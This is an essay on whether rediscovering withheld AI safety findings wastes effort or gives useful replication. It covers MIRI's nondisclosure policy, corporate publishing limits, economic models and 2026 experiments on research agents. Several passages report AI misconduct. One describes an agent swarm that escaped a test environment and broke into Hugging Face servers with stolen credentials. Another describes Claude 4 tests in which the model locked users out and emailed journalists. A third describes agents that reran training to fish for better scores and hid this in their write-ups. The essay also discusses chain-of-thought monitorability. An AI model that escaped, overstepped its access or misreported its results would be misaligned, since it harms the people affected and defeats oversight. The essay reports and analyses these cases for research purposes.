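# Whether independent rediscovery of withheld AI safety results is waste or useful replication

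## How safety results come to be withheld and found again

Much AI safety research appears openly in papers and on blogs, but some organisations withhold part of what they find, and outsiders sometimes reach the same findings without knowing about the earlier work. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. In the same post, MIRI conceded that the longer it took to decide what to release, the more likely others were to find a result independently in the meantime, "thereby wasting time on duplicated efforts".

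People make three competing claims about whether rediscovering withheld results is a waste. The first is that it is, because the field loses the time people spend finding what someone else already knows. The second is that it is useful replication, because an unprompted second discovery tests whether the result is robust (whether it still appears when methods, models or assumptions change), tends to frame the result differently, and teaches the people who make it how to do research. The third is that little was lost through either the secrecy or the repetition, because most of what safety organisations withheld had little value.

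A withheld result is a finding, positive or negative, that its discoverers have chosen not to make public. Suppose a company discovers that the software it uses to catch AI models cheating on tests misses one kind of cheating, and tells nobody outside. A year later, a university group that has heard nothing about this finds the same gap. The group has made a *rediscovery*, meaning it has independently reached a result that someone else already had. Sociologists of science would call the two findings together a *multiple discovery*, their term for two or more people independently making the same discovery, at the same time or years apart.

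Now suppose the company had published, and the university group had read the paper and run its own test to see whether the gap was real. That would be a *replication*, a test of a known claim with new data or methods. It is a direct replication if the group copies the company's procedure and a conceptual one if the group changes it, for instance by trying another company's models. Rediscovery differs from both because the second group does not know there is a claim to test.

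### MIRI's policy and its reasons

MIRI published a research agenda in 2014 on the mathematics of reasoning agents. By 2018 it had added a second line of work, a search for new foundations for machine learning that would be easier to inspect and steer than neural networks, and it did not plan to release the technical details any time soon. Under its new policy, which it called *nondisclosed-by-default*, results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first organisation in the field to stop publishing all of its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. MIRI largely gave up on the second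 line of work around 2020.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for withholding results, chiefly that the work might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. He described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion": making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example of harmless deconfusion was interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. This helps control errors but will never make the computer faster, so there is no reason to withhold it. Other deconfusion resembles probability theory, which can't classify cat photos on its own but was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight it had, and finding out where an insight leads can take years. It therefore wanted to hold results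 back, possibly for a very long time.

Soares wrote that the same worry was hindering the research itself. Staff knew that an idea about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) might speed up AI in general, and some shied away from having such ideas at all. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing discussed would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely and taking their brainstorming further. This evidence is thin because it consists of researchers' accounts of their own thinking, and MIRI offered no comparison of what they produced with and without this confidentiality.

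MIRI also believed that it was in a hurry, and it expected to reach the important insights sooner if its staff did research and left the explaining for later. Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. His example was Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists did well to skip while they waited for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. Machine learning researchers were not using the theories MIRI had already published, and people who had read some of its papers often misunderstood their purpose.

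The fear of helping AI developers is somewhat at odds with the view that outsiders could not use the ideas. An idea too undeveloped to help a sympathetic reader seems unlikely to help a company build a stronger system. MIRI could reply that the danger comes later, after other people have refined the idea. But then the benefit to other safety researchers would also come later, and the early state of the work would be no reason to discount that benefit.

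MIRI expected its policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and fundraising would be harder, researchers elsewhere would give less feedback, and keeping secrets would take effort. MIRI would also do less to speed up other people's research, though Soares was not very worried about that. MIRI still thought the policy would make its own research faster on balance. Its list of drawbacks does not include duplicated effort, which it mentioned only briefly, earlier, as one reason not to leave decisions about release too late. Soares did acknowledge that a few outsiders were pursuing the same problems and that losing the chance to collaborate with them was a real loss. He invited them to get in touch and to consider joining MIRI.

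### Four routes to an unshared result

MIRI's post combines several motives that appear separately elsewhere. One is to avoid an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In AI safety, the usual worry is that a finding will speed up dangerous capabilities. The most detailed public rules for handling such findings are in the internal policy published by Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The policy classes each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and colleagues with no need to know should not learn how many secret projects exist. The policy covers obvious cases, such as code that trains networks faster, but also Conjecture's interest in a publicly known technique, since that interest alone might draw attention to it.

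Under these rules, it is easier to make a project secret than to make it public. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and the default is to agree. Every member and a designated coordinator must consent before it moves from secret to private. Every member must consent again before it becomes public, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture justified this caution by calculating that if each of thirty people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all thirty do is about 21 per cent (0.95^30). It is 74 per cent if each person's chance is 99 per cent, and 4 per cent if it is 90 per cent.

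Conjecture also listed avoiding duplicate projects among its reasons for sharing information, and it gave the coordinator access to every secret so that at least one person would have a full overview. This protects the company from repeating its own work, but a researcher at another organisation cannot ask the coordinator whether a project has already been tried.

A company may also withhold a harmless finding because it would help a competitor or embarrass the company. The best-documented case of commercial withholding is Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times published accounts from current and former staff. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's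 *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. The Financial Times was writing about AI research in general, but a demonstration that a widely used model has a weakness is often a safety result, and outsiders with access to the model are well placed to find it again.

Many results probably stay private simply because writing them up takes weeks and researchers have other things to do. Soares gave an example in the 2018 post. While working on something else, he had found a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which was on MIRI's public agenda. The problem is roughly how a reasoning system can justify trusting a successor that reasons as well as it does. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he was not putting much time into papers. The solution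 was not meant to be secret, and MIRI had announced that it existed, but anyone still working on the problem would have to wait for the paper or solve it again.

The fourth route is the departure of staff who have signed nondisclosure agreements. Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign agreements that restate its policy, and it keeps people on record as knowing about a secret project after they stop working on it. Such agreements normally remain in force after the job ends, so a researcher who moves to another organisation may see new colleagues start on an approach that the old employer tried and abandoned, and be unable to tell them. Examples of specific safety results that went unpublished because of an agreement are hard to find, as one would expect when the people who could provide them have signed one.

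Some of these routes are more troubling than others. Someone who withholds a finding because it is dangerous believes that spreading it would do harm, and on that view rediscovery may be harmful whether or not it wastes time. That defence doesn't apply to a result that nobody got round to writing up. Outsiders seldom know why a result was withheld, and the organisation itself may not be sure. MIRI, for example, cited hazard, haste and low usefulness for the same body of work.

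### What the large developers publish

Outsiders have to estimate how much the largest AI companies withhold, using stated rules, complaints and occasional admissions. OpenAI has supplied all three. It predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, Axios reported. In August 2022 it released *Our approach to alignment research*, a plan to improve alignment methods by experiment. In the plan, as reproduced in *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*, the company committed to "openly sharing our alignment research when it's safe to do so" because it wanted every developer to be able to use the best techniques. Two years later Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left and gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

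In December 2025 OpenAI opened a blog for alignment research. *Hello World*, the first post, described it as a sort of lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", including work the company would not otherwise have published. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, Naomi Bashkansky, a member of the alignment team, recalled joining the company that January and finding more safety research than expected, much of which "didn't really have a place to go". It was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the company's researchers did not write on LessWrong, the web forum where much informal discussion of AI safety takes place. This is direct testimony that OpenAI had unshared safety work and that at least some of it stayed inside the company for lack of an outlet. Bashkansky does not indicate how much there was or how much of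 it the blog has since released.

Google DeepMind has tightened control over what its researchers publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts that seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy to the Financial Times, and said the purpose was to protect the company's lead. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new rules, which place a six-month embargo on certain papers and require several approvals before a researcher may publish. Another group working on the same question could start and finish its own version before the embargo ended, and the overlap between the two papers would then look like a coincidence.

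Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in January 2026 that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was speaking of AI research as a whole. DeepMind's safety researchers do still publish, including outside journals. One of them, replying to Bashkansky's announcement, wrote that the team mostly posts its informal work straight to LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

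There is less evidence about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It already had a blog for informal alignment research when OpenAI started one, and a commenter on OpenAI's announcement welcomed the decision to follow Anthropic's lead. Anthropic has also published findings that made its own product look bad. The report that accompanied Claude 4 in 2025 described tests in which the model, faced with serious wrongdoing by a user, locked the user out of computer systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and the police. Nobody outside the company can say what share of its safety findings it publishes.

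Secrecy between companies is also imperfect. Staff at the leading laboratories told Albergotti that it hardly affects progress, because people change employers so fast that the research might as well be public. Hassabis evidently disagrees, and neither side quantified the effect. If the staff are right, some apparent rediscoveries among the large companies are not independent, since the second company may have hired someone who knew the answer or which direction to avoid. Companies also share some findings deliberately, through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. A university group or small nonprofit that hires nobody from these companies gains little from this movement of staff, so independent rediscovery should be most common there.

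### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Findings also spread through conversation, and a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raised questions about which conversations are allowed. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

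OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

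Korbak, Wang and Balesni had given a different account the day before OpenAI's statement, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond their job mandates, and they denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR; he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable, and by the letter's account he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.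 He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not said which policies the three broke or how, and the people who wrote the letter were defending their own conduct. All three may have handled information carelessly, and the company's rules may also have been unclear, since by their account OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was going on.

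The case matters here because Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Any company that trains similar models may meet the same problem, and if it cannot learn the cause from OpenAI, it will have to look for it independently. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, employees will share fewer findings with outsiders in conversation, even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three people it dismissed.

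## The argument that rediscovery is wasted effort

If an organisation neither publishes a finding nor shares it informally, outsiders who need it have to rediscover it. In 2025 a researcher at MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety, made the clearest recent case that this is a waste. The researcher used the term *safety hoarding* for an AI company withholding important safety research for commercial reasons, such as marketing, public relations or worry about regulators. Other teams then spend time, money and computing power repeating finished work, while competing companies keep building more capable models without the withheld technique.

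The researcher thought more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explained most of the secrecy. But the waste argument doesn't depend on the motive, because an outside team loses just as much time whether the first team was guarding an advantage or just busy. The closest precedent the researcher found was in self-driving cars, whose makers are reluctant to share crash data partly because they see what they learn from it as a competitive edge.

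The MATS researcher preferred a world in which every company has a given safety technique, since less careful companies would otherwise operate without it until regulators required it. The researcher had considered that hoarding might favour the safest company, because the others would have to stop if regulators required a technique that only that company had.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the waste argument needs four premises:

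1. The organisation that found the result could have shared it cheaply.
2. The people who found it again had something better to do.
3. Time is short, so delay does damage.
4. The second finding adds nothing to the first.

Many results could plausibly be shared with little effort. A team that wants to know whether an approach has failed, or where a monitoring tool has a gap, may often need only a page of notes. The usual objection, which MIRI raised about its own half-formed ideas, is that notes good enough for a colleague may be useless to a stranger. Anthropic seems to face a milder version of this problem. A senior researcher there told the MATS researcher that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weigh how useful a result would be against the effort of publishing it.

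That calculation probably leads to too little publishing even when everyone means well. A team knows how many weeks a write-up will take, but it usually doesn't know how many outsiders are about to start the same project, so it has no good way to estimate how many months publishing could save them.

Besides taking time, sharing can help a company's competitors. Much of the safety research at large companies concerns *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too large or too hard for people to check directly. Such methods tend to make models more useful as well as safer, so competitors benefit when a company publishes them. The company will see that as a drawback, but for everyone else it is one only if speeding up those competitors is harmful. The MATS researcher suggested that companies could share such work privately through the Frontier Model Forum,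 which their lawyers and press officers might approve more readily. This would spare other member companies the duplicated work, but not university groups.

The argument assumes that the second team had something better to do. Researchers normally choose the project that seems best to them, but this team chose without knowing that the answer existed, and would have ranked the project lower if they had known. The loss depends on how good their next-best project was. A group with equipment and skills for one kind of experiment may have had only a much weaker alternative, in which case the field lost little. If organisations withhold many results, the alternative project may also have repeated existing work.

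People who think time is short usually expect companies to build, within years, AI systems that humans cannot control, and they think nobody can make up a lost year of safety research. The loss is greater if MIRI was right that researchers could resolve some confusions in its field only after resolving others, because one late result then delays everything that depends on it. The objection is that nobody was going to build on many of these results, so publishing them late delays no other work. And if time is extremely short, even a result published at once may come too late for anyone to use.

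A short deadline also weakens one of the main reasons for secrecy. MIRI acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to producing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can), MIRI's theoretical insights would have little time to influence how anyone built such systems, so publishing them would be less dangerous. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares was unwilling to commit to a course that was safe only if time was short. His caution was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but someone who is confident that time is short should find the waste argument stronger and the fear of slowly helping AI developers weaker.

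The premise that the second finding adds nothing is the disputed one.

### Counting the loss

Each premise affects a term in a simple account of what the field loses when one team finds a result that another has withheld:

loss = (cost of rediscovery − cost of reading and adapting a published result) + cost of the delay − benefit of the second finding

Suppose a company discovers a way to detect that a model is hiding its reasoning, and keeps it private. A year later, two outside researchers start on the same problem. They solve it in six months, which takes 12 researcher-months of work, and publish. If the company had published immediately, the two researchers could have read the paper and adapted the method to their own models in one researcher-month. The first term is therefore 12 − 1 = 11 researcher-months. This is the whole loss if the delay did no harm and the second finding had no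 benefit.

The delay adds to the loss. Suppose three other developers would have adopted the method within two months of its publication but instead get it after 18 months, 16 months late. If each of them releases a new model every four months, they release 12 models between them without the method. Someone then has to estimate the expected harm from each release. If it is as bad as losing two researcher-months, the delay adds 24 researcher-months, bringing the total loss to 35. The second finding would have to be worth at least that much to the field to offset the loss.

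The loss per release is much harder to estimate than the labour, and it matters more. At one researcher-month per release, the loss from the delay is already slightly larger than the duplicated work (12 researcher-months against 11). If the method would have prevented a serious accident, the loss might be equivalent to thousands of researcher-months, and the 11 would hardly matter. If the other developers would have ignored the paper, the delay does no harm. For an important safety technique, the labour is probably the smaller part of the loss, though discussions of duplicated effort tend to concentrate on it because it is easy to picture.

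If three outside teams each solve the problem without knowing about the others, the lost labour grows to 33 researcher-months, but the delay still ends when the first team publishes. The formula also leaves out the labour the company would have needed to write up the method. If that was two researcher-months, the avoidable labour falls from 11 to 9 with one outside team and from 33 to 31 with three. The company has to write the paper only once, so the case for publishing gets stronger the more people are likely to need the result.

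### Blaming the withholding or the rediscovery

People who call rediscovery a waste often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the organisation was wise to withhold the result. The formula addresses this by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the organisation published. The second is whether it is good that outsiders find the result once it has been withheld. By then, the alternative is that everyone else remains ignorant of the result, since publication is no longer an option.

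In the example, the two outside researchers' work looks wasteful on the first comparison, since they spent 12 researcher-months on something that could have taken one. It looks worthwhile on the second, because if they had worked on something else, the three developers would have kept shipping models without the method. With three releases every four months, and harm equivalent to two researcher-months from each, the method prevents six researcher-months' worth of harm every four months. After eight months, the harm prevented equals the 12 researcher-months they spent.

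So the waste belongs to the withholding. The outside researchers are repairing part of the damage, and it would be a mistake to advise them to avoid any topic that a company has probably already covered. The MATS researcher made a similar point in a qualification to the argument about hoarding: outsiders need not worry much about repeating a company's private work, because their version will be public and any developer can use it. (It may also help to confirm the original finding.)

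This defence of rediscovery holds only if the result is worth what the second team spends on it and the team publishes. If another company finds the method and also keeps it private, that company's own models benefit, but the next outsider still starts from nothing.

The answers change again if sharing the result would do harm. Suppose the method for detecting hidden reasoning also shows how to train a model to hide its reasoning better. Withholding it may then be right, even though outsiders lose 11 researcher-months each time they repeat the work. If a second team finds the method and publishes it, they will cause the harm that the first team was trying to prevent. If they also keep quiet, two groups must keep the secret, and by Conjecture's calculation the chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of people involved. For a dangerous enough result, it would be best if nobody outside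 looked for it, but the discoverers can hardly warn people off without hinting at what they found.

MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing each finding with recipients it chose, such as other closed safety groups or groups strongly committed to security and the common good. This could prevent some duplicated work without releasing the findings publicly, if the organisation knows who is working on the problem. It often won't, particularly when the outsiders are students or small groups who haven't published anything yet.

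Secrecy also offers less protection when rediscovery is likely. If outsiders are likely to find a dangerous result within a year and publish it, withholding it postpones the harm by about a year, which may be valuable if people use the time to prepare a defence. But withholding easily found results also causes the most duplicated work, so an organisation that expects others to find a result soon should be more willing to publish it than one that believes it is years ahead.

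### What economists have found about duplicated research

Economists have mostly studied duplication among firms that race for a patent. In the model that Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, analysed, *n* identical firms compete for one prize. Each firm decides how much to invest, *x*, and the investment buys it a rate of success, *h(x)*. The time until the firm makes the discovery is random, with an average of 1/*h(x)*. The first to succeed takes everything. If *a* is the combined success rate of a firm's rivals, *r* is the interest rate and *V/r* is what the prize is worth on the day someone wins it, then the firm's expected profit is

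(*V/r*) × *h(x)* / (*a* + *r* + *h(x)*) − *x*

Loury showed that each firm spends more than it would if the firms maximised their total profit. Extra spending raises a firm's chance of winning partly by lowering its rivals' chances, and it makes no difference to society which firm wins. Too many firms also enter the race, because newcomers keep joining as long as they expect a profit. However, the extra firms do shorten the average wait for the first success, 1/(*n* × *h(x)*), even though each firm spends less when it has more rivals.

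Loury's firms therefore waste money but get a result sooner, a trade that someone worried about a deadline might accept. Whether AI safety research offers the same trade depends on whether other researchers learn of the first success and stop, as firms do in a patent race.

Suppose, in a variation on Loury's model, that three teams pay their costs month by month instead of at the start. Each would take 12 months on average if it worked alone, and is equally likely to succeed in any month, however long it has been trying. The first success then comes after four months on average, by which time the teams have spent 12 team-months between them. A single team would have spent the same, so working in parallel saves eight months without adding labour. But if the winner keeps its result secret, the other two continue, and they take another six months and 12 team-months on average before one of them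 succeeds and publishes. Secrecy therefore doubles the labour and lengthens the public's wait from four months to ten. Both increases would be smaller if the losing teams had been making steady progress, because they would be closer to the answer when the first team found it.

Working in parallel is therefore often sensible when nobody has the answer. In *The simple economics of research portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argued that society usually does better to support several projects on a problem worth solving, because the outcome of any one project is uncertain. In their words, "parallelism need not imply waste". They made an exception for research in which one large project would be so much more efficient than several small ones that the gain outweighs the benefit of spreading the risk. They also thought that a society that supports parallel research should tolerate some duplicate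 successes, and expect them when scientists of similar ability pursue similar projects.

This justifies the outside team's decision to start, since the team still faces all of the original uncertainty, but it doesn't justify leaving the team uncertain when someone could fix that by publishing.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, studied a different kind of duplication. The firms in their model do research to reduce their own production costs. There is no single prize, and each firm must pay for its own improvement because it cannot use another firm's. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that each firm may do less research than would be best for society while the industry as a whole spends too much, because all the firms are paying for the same modest improvement. The situation the MATS researcher feared is closer to this than to a patent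 race. If five AI companies each build a private tool for monitoring their models, they may spend more in total than one excellent shared tool would cost, and each may end up with a worse tool.

Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, included duplication in a model of the whole economy. They assumed that the flow of new ideas rises with research effort raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. If λ is 0.5, doubling the amount of research produces only about 41 per cent more ideas. They weighed this effect against others, including the benefit that later researchers get from earlier discoveries and the share of an invention's value that its inventor doesn't capture. They found that the economy typically does too little research even after allowing for duplication.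 The exceptions required strong duplication together with a high interest rate.

λ can't serve as a measure of secrecy, because researchers can duplicate each other's work while publishing everything. But the result is a useful check on Loury's conclusion that too many firms join the race. His comparison sets aside any benefit to society beyond the prize, whereas most of the benefit of AI safety research goes to people other than those who pay for it. A business that buys an AI service bears only a tiny share of the risk of a global catastrophe, much as it bears only a tiny share of the harm from its greenhouse gases, and so it won't pay much extra to a developer that reduces the risk. There is probably too little safety research overall, and that makes duplication more expensive. When few people work on a subject, each month that one of them spends repeating a withheld result is harder to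 replace.

### Whether AI makes rediscovery cheap

Rediscovery would waste almost no labour if an AI system could find a withheld result again in a few days. An outside group could then describe its problem to an agent (a model that plans and carries out tasks by itself) and would hardly care whether a company had already solved it. Two experiments from 2026 tested something close to this by giving agents research problems that people had already solved but whose solutions the agents could not look up.

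*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the first results of InnovationEval, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. The test compared AI models' inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO belongs to post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They did not have to arrive at SDPO itself, and Epoch compared their improvement with SDPO's.

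Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol seems to have got even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless submitted write-ups that made the work look successful. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. While working, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A person would have to check every result from such an agent, so any estimate of the resources rediscovery uses should include that person's time as well as the computing bill.

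Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the other experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model built for tables of figures no longer resembles the expected data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. For each question, one of the original paper's authors then marked the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

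The personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the other scored 1, a "Strong Reject". The agents reviewed the literature and managed all the engineering, which included repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also began with sensible ideas, and both reviewers noticed that these resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, took weak results as refutations and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours and tried no new ones in the remaining 110. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

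This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use agents to recover withheld results. The agents got near the researchers' starting point quickly and cheaply, then convinced themselves to abandon it. A group that relied on such an agent might conclude that an approach doesn't work when a company has privately shown that it does.

More money would probably not have solved the problem, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software for running agents. Sol spent the whole budget in just over two days. It found more realistic data to work with, but it ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to pass off failures as successes. Misleading write-ups are therefore not inevitable, since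 these agents reported negative results openly.

Both experiments are small. InnovationEval had one target, a way to make models more capable rather than safer. Kirgis and colleagues had two questions, and their reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which might have influenced how they designed the study and read the results. The reviewers' criticisms are specific enough that bias seems unlikely to account for such low scores. A bigger reservation is that models are improving quickly. Developers released stronger models before Epoch had finished its write-up, and Owen and Bye think the models they tested did far better than those of a year earlier would have.

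Agents already do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, when the best claimed record was 2,600. They knew that a better method existed but not what it was. Kirgis and colleagues list the company's work on this kind of task among the cases in which agents have beaten human experts. They also list Anthropic's work on a safety problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic ran nine automated researchers on it in parallel, each starting from a different idea. The problem stands in for the one people will face if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the performance of the resulting strong model is the measure of each attempt.

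Rediscovering a withheld technique may therefore already be easy if the technique raises a known score. Rediscovery will probably stay hard when a result's value lies in asking the right question or noticing that a popular method rests on a mistake, because the agent has no score by which to judge its progress. An organisation could make rediscovery easier with little effort by announcing that it has a better method and how much the method improves a public measure. Others would then know there was something to find, as Prime Intellect's agents did. If the result is dangerous, that is a reason not to announce it.

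AI also reduces the labour needed to use published work, which is the other half of the labour term. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents can now reproduce published research far better than two years ago. If using a published result takes a day instead of one researcher-month, while rediscovery still takes 12 researcher-months, publication saves slightly more labour than before. But Epoch's later tests suggest that knowing about a method is not always enough to reproduce it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. A bare description of a withheld technique might therefore save outsiders less labour than the formula assumes, and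 working code might save them much more.

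## Whether a second discovery confirms the first

According to the waste argument, a second finding is worth nothing once the first exists. The main reply is that researchers are often wrong, and two teams who reach the same result without contact are less likely to be wrong than one. On this view, the two outside researchers in the earlier example spent 12 researcher-months producing both a method for detecting hidden reasoning and evidence that the company's version of it was not a fluke.

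### Why agreement counts as evidence

The biologist Richard Levins gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every mathematical model of a population leaves something out, so a biologist who derives a result from one model cannot tell whether it reflects nature or the model's simplifications. Levins recommended building several models that simplify in different ways, a method he summed up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He called a conclusion robust if all the models led to it.

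In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to science in general. People have good reason to believe in something they can detect in several independent ways, as when they can both see and touch an object. Any one of these ways can fail, but they are unlikely to all fail together.

Any single finding may be an error caused by a bug, an unusual model, a badly chosen test or luck. A second team that has had no contact with the first chooses its own code, models and tests, so an error that depends on the first team's choices is unlikely to recur. A real effect should appear in both teams' work, so an effect that both report is more likely to be real.

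An ordinary replication provides the same kind of evidence, but the people who run it know what answer to expect. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example in a 1974 speech. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later physicists' figures rose gradually instead of jumping to the correct value. According to Feynman, physicists who got a number well above Millikan's searched for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number close to his searched less hard.

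An AI safety researcher who trains a language model chooses among many settings and wordings, and can keep adjusting them until a published result appears. A team that has never heard of the result can't adjust towards it. This is the one advantage rediscovery has over ordinary replication, though someone who arranges a replication can get the same advantage by hiding the first answer from the second team. Wishful thinking can still mislead the second team, since they may keep adjusting until they get an exciting result of their own.

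### What the second finding is worth

Suppose researchers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a proposed safety technique works. If it does, a team that tests it will find that it works 80 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the test will fool the team 20 per cent of the time. After one team reports success, the probability that the technique works is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent

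If a second, fully independent team also reports success, it is

0.3 × 0.8² / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2²) ≈ 87 per cent

The odds that the technique works start at 3 to 7. Each independent success multiplies them by four, because a success is four times as likely if the technique works (80 per cent) as if it doesn't (20 per cent). One success raises the odds to 12 to 7, and a second raises them to 48 to 7.

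Suppose that half the time the second team repeats whatever the first team got, right or wrong, perhaps because both used the same flawed test. Once the first team has succeeded, the second team's chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90 per cent if the technique works and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 per cent if it doesn't. The second success therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to 18 to 7, which is a 72 per cent probability that the technique works. It adds about 9 percentage points instead of 24. Even if the second team repeats the first only one time in five, the probability is 80 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if the teams are independent.

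The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly shared errors reduce the value of agreement. A single test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent instead of 20 would raise the probability to 87 per cent without a second team. If the first organisation can improve its own test that much in less than 12 researcher-months, it can get the same assurance with less work than rediscovery takes.

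### Who can see the agreement

The calculation assumes that somebody knows about both findings. If the first is secret, outsiders see only the second, so they reach only 63 per cent. Only the organisation that withheld the first finding can compare the two and reach 87 per cent.

| What the second team reports | Outsiders' estimate | The withholding company's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 63% |
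| The technique works | 63% | 87% |
| The technique doesn't work | 10% | 30% |

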